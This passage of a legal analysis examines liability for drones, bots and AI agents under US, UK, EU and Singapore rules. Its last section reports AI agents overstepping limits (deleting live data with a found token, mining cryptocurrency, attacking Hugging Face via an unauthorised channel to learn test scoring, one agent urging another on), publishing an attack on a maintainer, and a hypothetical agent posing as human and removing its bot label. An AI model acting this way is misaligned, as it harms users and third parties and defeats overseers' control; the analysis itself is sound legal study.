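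Registration in the United States identifies a drone's owner but proves little about who controlled it. Under federal law, a certificate of registration is not even evidence of ownership when ownership is in dispute. Investigators usually start with the drone and trace the person from it. In September 2017 a small drone struck a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, and a broken motor and part of one of the drone's arms lodged in the helicopter. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, traced the buyer through a serial number on the motor and the manufacturer's sales records. He had been flying the drone about two and a half miles away, out of his sight. When it failed to return, he assumed it had malfunctioned and fallen into the water, and he learned of the collision from the investigators. The sales records identified him as the buyer, but his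 own account and his flight logs established that he had been the pilot.

The FAA's Remote ID rule, enforced since March 2024, makes such searches easier. Most drones that require registration must now broadcast an identification number, their position, height and speed, and the position of the control station. Drones with an add-on module broadcast their take-off point instead of the control station's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to the owner's registration record.

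A drone's identification number alone is like the internet address in *Cobbler*, which led to a subscriber but did not identify the person who downloaded the film. Unlike the speed cameras in Washington, the broadcast also shows where the person in control was, because it includes the control station's position. If the signal came from Ben's garden while he was at home alone, he will find it hard to blame a neighbour. If it came from a park, the owner's name is only a first step towards finding the pilot. For a drone supervised from a distant office, the broadcast may identify the company's building without showing which employee was on duty.

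### Part 108 moves responsibility to the company

Part 107 is written for pilots who can see their drones, and anyone who wants to fly farther generally needs a waiver from the FAA. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Part 108 would exist alongside Part 107 and let qualified companies fly without a separate waiver for each case, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

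The proposal would make the company responsible for most of what Part 107 requires of the pilot. The company would have an operations supervisor, responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights and can step in. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the company's duties, including tailored training, detailed records, staff who are qualified and fit for duty, and cybersecurity policies. Some staff would also need a security check by the Transportation Security Administration.

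These duties resemble those of a trading firm more than those of a pilot. After a crash under Part 107, the FAA looks first at the pilot's decisions in the air. Under Part 108, it could also examine whether the company trained its coordinators and protected its control systems. A coordinator who followed the company's procedures exactly could be blameless, even if the company broke the rules by adopting bad procedures.

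The proposal would also change who has to avoid a collision. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. A crewed aircraft's pilot who failed to give way could then be the one at fault. The FAA reopened comments on this part in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

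Part 108 was not law at the start of December 2026. The 2 April deadline set by an executive order had passed, and Congress had set another for 7 December. The White House office that reviews federal regulations had been examining the final rule since 10 July, and Ryan reported on 3 December that the review was still going on. Until the final rule takes effect, Part 107 and its waivers continue to apply.

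### A lost radio link

On 4 July 2019 a company called Alauda was demonstrating a 95 kg drone at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England when its remote pilot lost control. The pilot used the emergency cut-off, which should have stopped the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace that airliners use while waiting to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody.

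Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the company had not designed, built or tested the drone to any recognisable standard. It also found untrue statements in the company's safety case, the document setting out why the flight would be safe. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, had approved the flight without meeting the company or inspecting the drone.

Nobody could steer or stop the drone at Goodwood, but the loss of control resulted from earlier choices by people who could have made the flight safer. If the drone had hit a house, section 76 would have made the owner pay for the damage regardless of those choices. To defend a prosecution, the company would have had to prove that reasonable care could not have prevented the cause, and the cut-off's failure would have been the main evidence against the company. An emergency stop, like the kill functions that trading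 firms must have, helps a company in law only if the company can show that it works.

American law deals with lost control more directly. Under Part 107 the pilot in command must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". Losing control is therefore not an excuse in itself, because the pilot must plan for it before take-off. Useful evidence would include records of the pre-flight radio link test and of the setting that makes the drone fly home or land when the link fails, and a log showing that the drone did so.

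The European regulation does not address switching between piloted and autonomous flight, so it is unclear whether a drone that loses its link becomes an autonomous operation. The regulation describes an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot cannot intervene, which fits a drone that has lost its link. On that reading, a flight could become autonomous by accident, and the pilot's duties would pass to the operator mid-flight. The better reading is that the definition describes the kind of operation the company planned, because otherwise pilots would escape responsibility just when their preparations failed. The Law Commission recommended that any future rules allowing a switch should specify who is responsible "before, during and after a transition".

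### A stolen or hijacked drone

The Rome Convention would probably treat someone who hijacks a drone's control signal like a thief who physically takes the drone, because Article 4 covers anyone who "makes use of" an aircraft without consent and does not require physical possession. The owner would then have to prove due care to prevent the use, which in a hijacking means encrypting signals, keeping software current and protecting passwords. An owner who ignored the manufacturer's warning about a security flaw would probably share liability with the hijacker.

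If the drone came down in Germany, the victim would probably have to prove the owner's carelessness, whereas in Britain the owner's care might make no difference to a claim under section 76. The owner's lack of consent matters more in a prosecution. An operator who neither caused nor permitted the flight has not committed the main British offence, and under the American definition a person who never authorised the flight was not operating the drone.

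Britain's hijacking offence is out of date because it requires the offender to be on board an aircraft in flight and to use force or threats. A person who takes over a drone by computer cannot commit it, though other offences may apply. The Beijing Protocol, a 2010 treaty, extends hijacking to seizure by "technological means" and drops the requirement to be on board. Britain has signed but not ratified it. The Law Commission recommended changing the British offence to match. It also proposed extending the period covered by the offence, from the start of preparations for a flight until 24 hours after landing. An attacker who tampers with a parked drone's software during that period could then be guilty of hijacking.

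The owner still has to show that the attack happened. Remote ID may wrongly implicate the owner, since a hijacked drone can keep broadcasting the owner's identification number. A flight record would be better evidence if it showed commands from a second controller, or false position signals that pulled the drone off its planned course. Because that record may be on the owner's own machine, an owner who can produce it is in a stronger position than the account holder whose platform keeps the login history. But an owner who has lost the drone may also have lost the record, unless the drone sent its data elsewhere during the flight.

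The Law Commission also dealt with the opposite situation, in which a person sets up a system to cause harm but does not decide exactly what it does. Endangering an aircraft by communicating false information is already an offence. The Law Commission wants the offence to cover a person who deliberately deploys an autonomous system to send such information, even if that person did not devise the exact content. The prosecution would have to prove that the person deployed the system for that purpose. The extended offence would cover someone who tells an AI agent to confuse air traffic systems and leaves the wording to the agent, but not Ben, whose agent made a threat he had not wanted.

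### One person and many drones

Automation lets one person supervise a whole fleet. Suppose Ben's company grows and an employee, Dev, watches thirty delivery drones from an office. The software flies them, and he can override any of them. Part 107 requires a waiver for one pilot to control more than one drone at a time. Outside the lowest-risk category, British law does not specifically prohibit this, but it does not clearly say that one person can be the pilot of several drones. The Law Commission recommended that the law say so explicitly if the regulator authorises such flights. It rejected a fixed limit on the number of drones and would let the regulator decide case by case.

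Some in the industry wanted a new legal role of *flight supervisor* for people like Dev. The Law Commission decided that a supervisor who can override the system, even "only by exception", is already a remote pilot. It argued that the two roles would be hard to tell apart and that nobody yet has enough experience to define a new one. The decision keeps a pilot responsible for every flight, but it can give a pilot's duties to someone with very little practical control.

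Suppose two of Dev's drones signal an emergency in the same second, one over a school and the other over a river, and he can save only one. He attends to the drone over the school, and the other hits a boat. Because he could have intervened in either flight on its own, the definition makes him the pilot of the drone that hit the boat. In a British prosecution he could argue that he could not have avoided the accident by taking reasonable care, and he should succeed if the logs show both alarms and his immediate response.

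His employer would find the same excuse harder to prove, because it chose to give him thirty drones. The most important evidence would be how the company arrived at thirty, how often alarms had overlapped in earlier weeks, and whether it had tested how quickly a supervisor could respond to two alarms at once. If alarms had overlapped every day and the company had added more drones anyway, it could hardly call the accident unavoidable. The victim on the boat would not need any of this evidence to claim compensation from the drone's owner under section 76.

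## Bot disclosure laws: the person who uses a bot

Investigators can trace a drone from a serial number or a broadcast signal, but someone deceived by a bot on a social network usually has only a made-up name to go on. Bot disclosure laws apply to whoever "uses" or deploys the bot, but none creates a presumption about who that is, so the state must prove it in the ordinary way. The older laws also require proof that this person meant to deceive, which is hard to find if an AI agent deceived someone without being asked to. Several newer laws drop that requirement, though some of them put the duty on the developer or cover only certain businesses.

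### California's 2018 law

California's bot law took effect on 1 July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, a bot is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". The bot is therefore the account, not the software that runs it. Because somebody sets up every bot, the definition makes sense only if "the result of a person" means that a person wrote or chose the particular posts. On that reading, an AI agent's account fits the definition well.

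The offence is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. The state would have to prove that:

1. the account was a bot
2. the defendant used it to communicate online with a person in California
3. the defendant intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity
4. the purpose was knowingly to deceive the person about the content of the communication
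5. the aim was to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

The fourth requirement, deception about content, is easy to overlook. A bot that poses as a cyclist and gives the correct price of bicycle lights misleads readers about its identity, but perhaps not about the content. If it claims to have ridden with the lights for two winters, the content is false too.

A person who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed" to inform the people the bot deals with. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), written for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (ABTL), the litigator Richard Schwartz thought that a label in the account's name or biography would probably be enough. He also said that the law covers only social media platforms with at least 10 million users, which seems to be a mistake. The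 code uses that figure to define an "online platform", but the offence concerns communication "online", which includes any public-facing website.

The offence does not treat the registered account holder as the user of the bot. A prosecutor could use registration details, payments and login records as evidence, but the defendant could stay silent and argue that they prove too little. The state cannot simply pursue the platform instead, because the law exempts service providers of online platforms (Akin Gump, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). An earlier draft would have required platforms to investigate and remove bots that users reported, but legislators dropped that requirement.

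Nobody seems to have publicly reported an enforcement case in the seven years since the law took effect. The law names no enforcer and sets no penalty of its own, and Schwartz thought courts were unlikely to let private individuals sue under it. A legislative committee expected the state to spend only tens of thousands of dollars on investigations and prosecutions. Schwartz also pointed out that anyone who broke the law would probably be committing fraud or negligent misrepresentation too, if the victim had justifiably relied on the deception. The law therefore adds little when its two kinds of intent can be proved, and it does not apply otherwise.

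### Ticket bots and the "ability to control"

The U.S. federal *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) makes control an explicit ground of liability. It prohibits circumventing a technological measure that a ticket issuer uses to enforce its posted purchasing limits. It also prohibits selling a ticket obtained that way if the seller took part directly in the circumvention, "had the ability to control" it, or knew or should have known about it.

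The ability to control the purchases means being able to stop them, which is one of the four senses of control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, must prove this ability because the Act does not presume it from any fact that is easier to prove. But the Act joins its conditions with "or", so a seller who could have stopped the purchases can be liable without having known about them.

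Despite its name, the Act may apply to people who do not use bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), ticket brokers argued that it did not cover them because they used no bots. The FTC alleged that they had obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and had used 49 of them to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. In April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case. The Act applies to "any person" and its text never mentions bots, and the court reasoned that bots, the humans who write their code, or people working together could all cause the same harm.

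The dispute over "ability to control" concerns Ticketmaster. In 2025 the FTC and seven states sued the company and its owner, Live Nation, over tickets that brokers had bought in breach of the limits and then resold on Ticketmaster's site. They did not accuse Ticketmaster of making the purchases. In its brief, the FTC (2026) argued that Ticketmaster could identify the brokers and cancel their excess purchases but generally did not, and that its ability to control them was enough "alone". It also argued that if only the original buyer could be liable for reselling, the control and knowledge conditions would be pointless, since buyers always control and know about their own purchases.

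Live Nation replied in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) that Congress passed the Act to help platforms fight scalpers, not to make platforms liable when somebody evades their security measures. The company also denies that it sells resold tickets, on the ground that it never owns them. The FTC answers that Ticketmaster takes the buyer's money, cancels the original ticket and issues a new one.

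In September 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case (Houghton 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). The ruling lets the FTC gather evidence but does not settle whether Ticketmaster broke the law. In October Live Nation called the FTC's reading a "perversion" of the Act (Houghton 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The FTC has the better argument about control, because the Act's text does not exempt a party whose own security measures were evaded. Whether Ticketmaster "sells" the tickets is more open to dispute.

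Unlike California's bot law, the BOTS Act names its enforcers and carries penalties, and the authorities enforce it. In July 2026 a Georgia broker, Elite Events and Tickets, agreed to pay $300,000 to settle FTC allegations (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). In October the Justice Department sued REPS & Company and three of its executives, alleging that they used bots and thousands of accounts to buy 18.5 million tickets (Alston, 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*).

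An AI agent could break these limits without being asked to. Suppose Ann tells her agent to get ten tickets for a concert with a limit of four. It opens three accounts under invented names and buys all ten, and Ann sells the two she does not need. She might argue that only a "person" can violate the Act and that no person circumvented anything. The FTC would answer that she did, using the agent. The ban on circumvention does not mention intent, and if a court treated the purchases as hers, her instruction and her power to stop the agent would make it hard for her to deny control. Her surprise at the invented accounts would matter more to the penalty, because civil penalties require actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances.

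### Singapore's offence of making a bot

Under section 8 of Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019, a person commits an offence by making or altering a bot with the intention of communicating a false statement of fact in Singapore, or of enabling someone else to do so. The offence is complete before the bot has posted anything, so the prosecution does not have to show who was running it when it posted. The Act defines a bot as any computer program made or altered to run automated tasks, which is broad enough to cover an AI agent. An individual faces a fine of up to S$30,000, up to three years in prison, or both, and the maximum is higher if the falsehood is likely to harm certain public interests, such as national security or an election.

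This helps against someone who builds a network of fake accounts and sells it to a political campaign, because the builder is liable whoever uses the network. It works badly when an agent starts lying by itself. Suppose Ben's agent invents a safety recall of a rival's bicycle lights. The developer made the agent but did not intend it to spread falsehoods. Ben arguably altered it by writing its instructions, but he wanted it to sell his own lights. If the agent then writes a small program that repeats the story from fifty accounts, that program is also a bot, but no person made it.

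The Act's milder measures depend less on state of mind. A minister who considers it in the public interest can order a person who communicated a falsehood to publish a correction, even if that person had no reason to think the statement false. To order a correction from Ben, the government would only need to treat the agent's post as his communication.

### Newer duties to say that it is a machine

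AB 410, a 2025 California bill, would have removed the intent requirement from the state's bot law. According to the committee analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the bill as introduced required the bot itself to disclose that it was a bot, to answer truthfully when asked and not to mislead anyone about its identity. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy objected that the bill's definition of a bot seemed to treat generative AI as equivalent to a person. The committee then proposed amendments that put the duty on anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously, who would have to "ensure" that the bot did these things.

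AB 410 would have imposed a non-transferable duty, without requiring proof that anyone meant to deceive. A committee held the bill in August 2025, and it went no further, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that requiring every bot to identify itself would violate the constitutional right to free speech. In its analysis, the committee replied partly by citing Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 Supreme Court case, that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the expressive choice. An agent's independence makes its user's intent harder to prove, but if Barrett is right, it also makes a law that does not require intent easier to justify.

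Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the developer, which the Act calls the *provider*, to design a system that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with a machine. They must learn this at the first interaction at the latest, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but it proposed no such extension for this duty. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

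Deployers have other duties under Article 50, such as disclosing that a video is a deepfake. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Ben is a deployer when he uses an agent to promote his lights, but Ann is not a deployer when she uses one to sell her own car. If Ben had an agent built for his shop and put it into service under his own name, he could also be its provider and would then have the duty to inform customers.

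American states have mostly put the duty on the business that deals with the customer:

- *Utah* (2024, amended in 2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly asks. The business is protected if the AI system itself discloses what it is at the outset and throughout.
- *Maine* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the consumer receives a clear notice.
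- *New York* has required companies that run AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation, since November 2025. A separate law on computer-generated performers in advertisements, in force since June 2026, applies only to an advertiser with actual knowledge that the advertisement contains one.
- *California* already requires companies that run companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. In September 2026 it adopted AB 1609, which covers customer service chatbots used by businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

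Under AB 1609, a large business must not represent that its chatbot is human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can enforce it. A business is excused if "unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control" left it unable to comply. Following commercially reasonable standards counts as proof of good faith, but only for the separate duty to connect customers to a human. A business therefore cannot use a sensible compliance programme as a defence if its chatbot fails to disclose that it is artificial.

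### An agent that passes for a person

Suppose Ben has labelled his BrightLane account as automated and told the agent to keep the label. One night the agent opens a second account, posing as "Maya", a commuter who loves BrightLane lights. Carla, who is thinking of buying a set, asks whether Maya is a real person, and the agent says yes. It also deletes the label from the BrightLane account because labelled posts get fewer replies. Ben learns all this the next morning. The table shows how each law would probably apply if Carla lived in the place it protects.

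| Law | Opens the Maya account unasked | Tells Carla that Maya is human | Deletes the BrightLane label |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Fails: Ben had no intent to mislead and may not have "used" the account | Fails: no intent | Fails: no intent |
| Singapore, section 8 | Fails: Ben did not make or alter the agent to spread falsehoods | Fails for the same reason | Does not apply, since the section has no labelling rule |
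| EU, Article 50 | Reaches the developer, and Ben only if he is also the provider | Same | Same |
| Utah | Reaches Ben only if a customer asks | Reaches Ben | Reaches Ben only if a customer asks |
| Maine | Reaches Ben if a reasonable consumer would be misled | Reaches Ben | Reaches Ben if a reasonable consumer would be misled |
| California, AB 1609 | Would reach a large business if the account serves its customers | Same | Same |

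Whether a disclosure law covers the Maya account depends on what the law says a person must have "used". California's 2018 law defines a bot as an account, so Ben can argue that he never used the Maya account because he did not know it existed. Maine's law covers the use of a chatbot or other technology, and Ben was certainly using the agent, whatever name it posted under. Maine's wording suits agents better, because an agent can open new accounts faster than its deployer can find out about them.

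Businesses can foresee that their bots may deny being machines. The committee's analysis of AB 410 cites a *WIRED* test of a customer service bot from Bland AI, in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot was instructed to disclose that it was AI but was easily manipulated into claiming to be human. After such reports, a large business would struggle to call its chatbot's denial "unforeseen" under AB 1609. It might still argue that the chatbot's words were not the business's own representation, but that would not help with the separate duty to disclose, which does not depend on who made the statement.

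Utah's law goes further and bars the defence that generative AI made the statement. But it requires disclosure only in response to a clear question, so Ben would not have broken that rule if Carla had believed Maya was a person and bought the lights without asking.

If Ben had left the label in place and the agent had used the BrightLane account to deny being a machine, California's 2018 law might protect him even though Carla was deceived. The law requires a disclosure reasonably designed to inform people, and a prominent label probably meets that standard. In Maine, the false answer might make the label inadequate, because the test there is whether a reasonable consumer would be misled.

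The committee's analysis also suggests that Ben could have protected the label by putting it in a banner that the agent cannot edit, instead of in the account's profile, where the agent can remove it. A banner above the chat or a fixed first message is simple to program. Making sure that a model always answers truthfully is harder, because testers have to look for the questions it answers falsely.

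As with the agent's threat, Ben's position under California's 2018 law changes once he finds out about the deception. Until then, the label he set is good evidence that he did not want to mislead anyone. If he leaves Maya running after that because sales are up, a court could infer that he intends the deception. A prosecutor would still have to prove that he had read the conversation with Carla.

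## When an AI agent does what its deployer did not expect

Ben's agent has by now threatened a reviewer, invented a customer called Maya and deleted its own label, all while Ben was asleep. He expected none of it. That alone does not settle how much control he had, because a surprised deployer may still have chosen the goal, limited the means, been able to stop the agent and taken the benefit. Which of these he lost depends on how the agent departed from what he expected. Departures come in five kinds:

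1. *A mistake within the task.* The agent does its job and gets something wrong.
2. *Exceeding authority.* The agent takes a step, or uses access, that the deployer never allowed.
3. *An unset goal.* The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.
4. *Hijacking.* A third party takes over the agent, for example by planting instructions that it obeys.
5. *A missing deployer.* The agent runs on after the person who set it going has left, or when nobody can find that person.

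One incident can be of several kinds at once.

### Mistakes within the task

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article with made-up quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the writers asked a chatbot for quotations or for the whole article, and that it invented the quotations because his blog blocks AI programs. The site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated them.

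If that guess is right, the site lost very little control. It chose the task, benefited from the readership, and could have stopped the article by checking the quotations. Its only failure of control was letting a program supply quotations without a source for each. Chatbots are well known for inventing quotations, so an editor can hardly call the error unforeseeable. A deployer has the weakest grounds for an autonomy defence when the mistake is of this kind.

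### Exceeding authority

PocketOS, a small company, makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held the live customer data.

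In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, describes the next morning, a Saturday, when drivers were arriving to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model generates an explanation after the event the same way it generates any other text. It is better evidence that the rules were in place.

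Crane had chosen the goal, but his limits on the means were inconsistent, because his written rules forbade the deletion while the token permitted it. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed". Crane says that he created the token only to manage web domains and had no warning that it could delete data. Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab partly concedes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that Railway offered tokens with narrower powers but did not make it obvious which one to pick. One of Crane's most important limits therefore depended on how Railway, another company, designed its product.

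Crane also had no chance to stop the agent within nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that customers can undo such a deletion within 48 hours. A deployer can therefore keep some control over an agent's act even after it happens, if somebody has made the act reversible.

### Goals nobody set

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of a coding agent on Alibaba Cloud's servers, when the firewall flagged traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the agent's commands had caused the traffic and diverted computing power from the training. None of its tasks included or required mining.

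OpenAI's agents developed a goal of their own from one the company had given them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

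Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the tests were scored. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. It did not help them, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to get past.

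OpenAI chose to run the tests, but it did not choose the break-in and gained nothing from it. Its limits on how the agents could pursue their goal failed, partly because it ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it gives its customers' models. OpenAI describes the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the goal, but people at OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time and did not know that they needed to. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI started shutting the tests down after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

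A deployer can also benefit when its agent pursues a goal the deployer did not set. *Operational Agency* (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents to gather material, and they copy huge amounts of copyrighted text. The user chose a lawful goal and does not know about the agents that broke the law, but still receives the report.

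### Hijacking

Hijacking can take more control from the deployer than any other departure from what the deployer expected. A stranger chooses the goal and the means and usually takes the benefit, and the deployer keeps at most the power to switch the agent off. It is not always clear what counts as a hijacking. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses a case in which someone other than the agent's owner made the request, and whether that person was at fault. It notes that people tend to treat the owner as responsible, although agents "do not reliably behave as if they are accountable to that owner".

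Suppose Ben lets his agent answer anyone who writes to it, and it gives a rival his customer list when asked. The rival did not break in, and Ben's failure to limit the agent explains most of what happened. If the rival had instead hidden instructions for the agent in a product review, Ben would look more like the owner of a stolen van.

The OpenAI case included one agent steering another, with no outsider involved. One agent recognised in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. The company could not plead hijacking on these facts because it had deployed both agents.

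### When nobody can find the deployer

The Ars Technica article was about an agent that had attacked Shambaugh in a blog post. In February 2026 the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to matplotlib. It ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI assistants. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported at the time that the agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Days later the agent was still active and nobody had come forward as its operator.

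Its deployer then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work. When it reported other people's comments, the deployer usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication but, as Shambaugh notes in a later post, left the agent running for six more days. The deployer had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

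Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote or prompted it with no agent involved. He cites the speed of the work and an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity as evidence for the first explanation. But the deployer could not be verified and had reason to play down their part. Shambaugh treats the deployer fairly, but nobody can check his estimates without the agent's full records.

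The deployer still had control in most of the four senses. They chose the agent's goal and could have stopped it at any time. They also could have limited the means it used, although they may have let it rewrite the file that defined its personality. Shambaugh, however, could no longer find the deployer.

An agent can also be left without a deployer. If Ben closes his business and forgets about the agent, it may go on posting until the payments run out, and in practice only the companies that host it could stop it. When no deployer can be found, the apparent agent may be a person posing as one, whose autonomy defence would be a lie. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity there.

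### The five kinds under the four regimes

The table applies one or two rules from each regime to each kind of departure. Each cell lists the person the rule names, whether that is the right person (the one best placed to prevent the act), and what that person could say in reply.

| Departure | Online safety: UK Act, section 192(7) | Trading: the EU's RTS 6 | Drones: Rome Convention | Bot disclosure: Maine; California's 2018 law |
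|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake within the task | An assumed controller, or the deployer if known. Right person. An honest error may show that there was no guilty mind. | The firm. Right person. Surprise is no excuse, though careful testing may help. | The operator, presumed to be the registered owner. Right if the owner ran the flight. The owner can prove that somebody else did. | Maine: the business, rightly, unless it gave clear notice. California: nobody, without intent. |
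| Exceeding authority | The assumed controller or known deployer. Right person, whose instructions may show the opposite intention. | The firm. Right, because it had to set the limits. An agent that broke through them is evidence against it. | The operator. Right person. Disobedience by staff is no excuse, and disobedience by software is unlikely to be one. | Maine: the business, rightly, even if the agent deleted the notice. California: nobody, without intent. |
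| Unset goal | The assumed controller, who may have meant nothing of the kind. A known deployer can show this. | The firm, rightly, for poor controls. It cannot reply that the model taught itself. | The operator, rightly, who was still using the drone. No reply. | Maine: the business, rightly. California: probably nobody, especially if the agent opened the account. |
| Hijacking | The hijacker, if steering an agent once counts as control. Right person. The post still comes down. | The firm, for weak security. Only partly right. It can show that it protected and tested its systems. | The hijacker, and whoever was entitled to control the flight. The latter can prove due care. | Maine: perhaps still the business, which is wrong if its security was sound. California: a hijacker who meant to deceive buyers or voters. |
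| Missing deployer | An assumed person, so the rule needs no name. Nobody is there to reply. | The firm, or the broker whose trading code it used. Right, because the broker could cut it off. Neither can plead absence. | The registered owner, if there is one. Often right. The owner can prove that somebody else was the operator. | Nobody, until the state proves who used the bot. |

The trading column has somebody in every row because the trading rule does not depend on who did what. This can be hard on the firm. Suppose a trading firm had been in Crane's position, with a bought agent, written rules and a vendor's token that could do more than the firm knew. Under RTS 6, complaining about the vendor would not help the firm, just as having an unexpected fault did not help Knight Capital. The rule is defensible because a trading firm can refuse to use a product it does not understand. It would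 be harsher on a small software company, which has less power to make a supplier explain its tokens.

Section 192(7) also provides a person to assess whenever a bot posts, but inferences about that person's state of mind are least reliable when the agent pursued a goal nobody had set. A moderator reading the attack on Shambaugh would probably imagine a resentful owner seeking revenge. If Shambaugh's odds are right, that moderator would be wrong about the owner three times out of four. If the deployer then came forward, the provider would have to consider the actual person, who had apparently not wanted the attack but had told the agent not to ask. Giving that instruction might amount to recklessness if the deployer had recognised the risk.

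Bot disclosure laws would have helped Shambaugh least of all, because the agent was already openly identified as an AI program. Under these laws, readers learn that they are dealing with a machine but not whose machine it is. Even a disclosure law that did not require intent would have left him looking for the deployer.

### Does surprise show a lack of control?

A deployer in any of these cases could argue that an unexpected act proves a lack of control. On this view, controlling an act means having power over it, and nobody can direct or forbid what they could not foresee. Journalists covering the July break-ins took this idea seriously. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) wrote that the law would be clear if a person had done the same, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent.

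In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce found existing law largely adequate, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the statement did not settle liability for agents that act autonomously over many steps.

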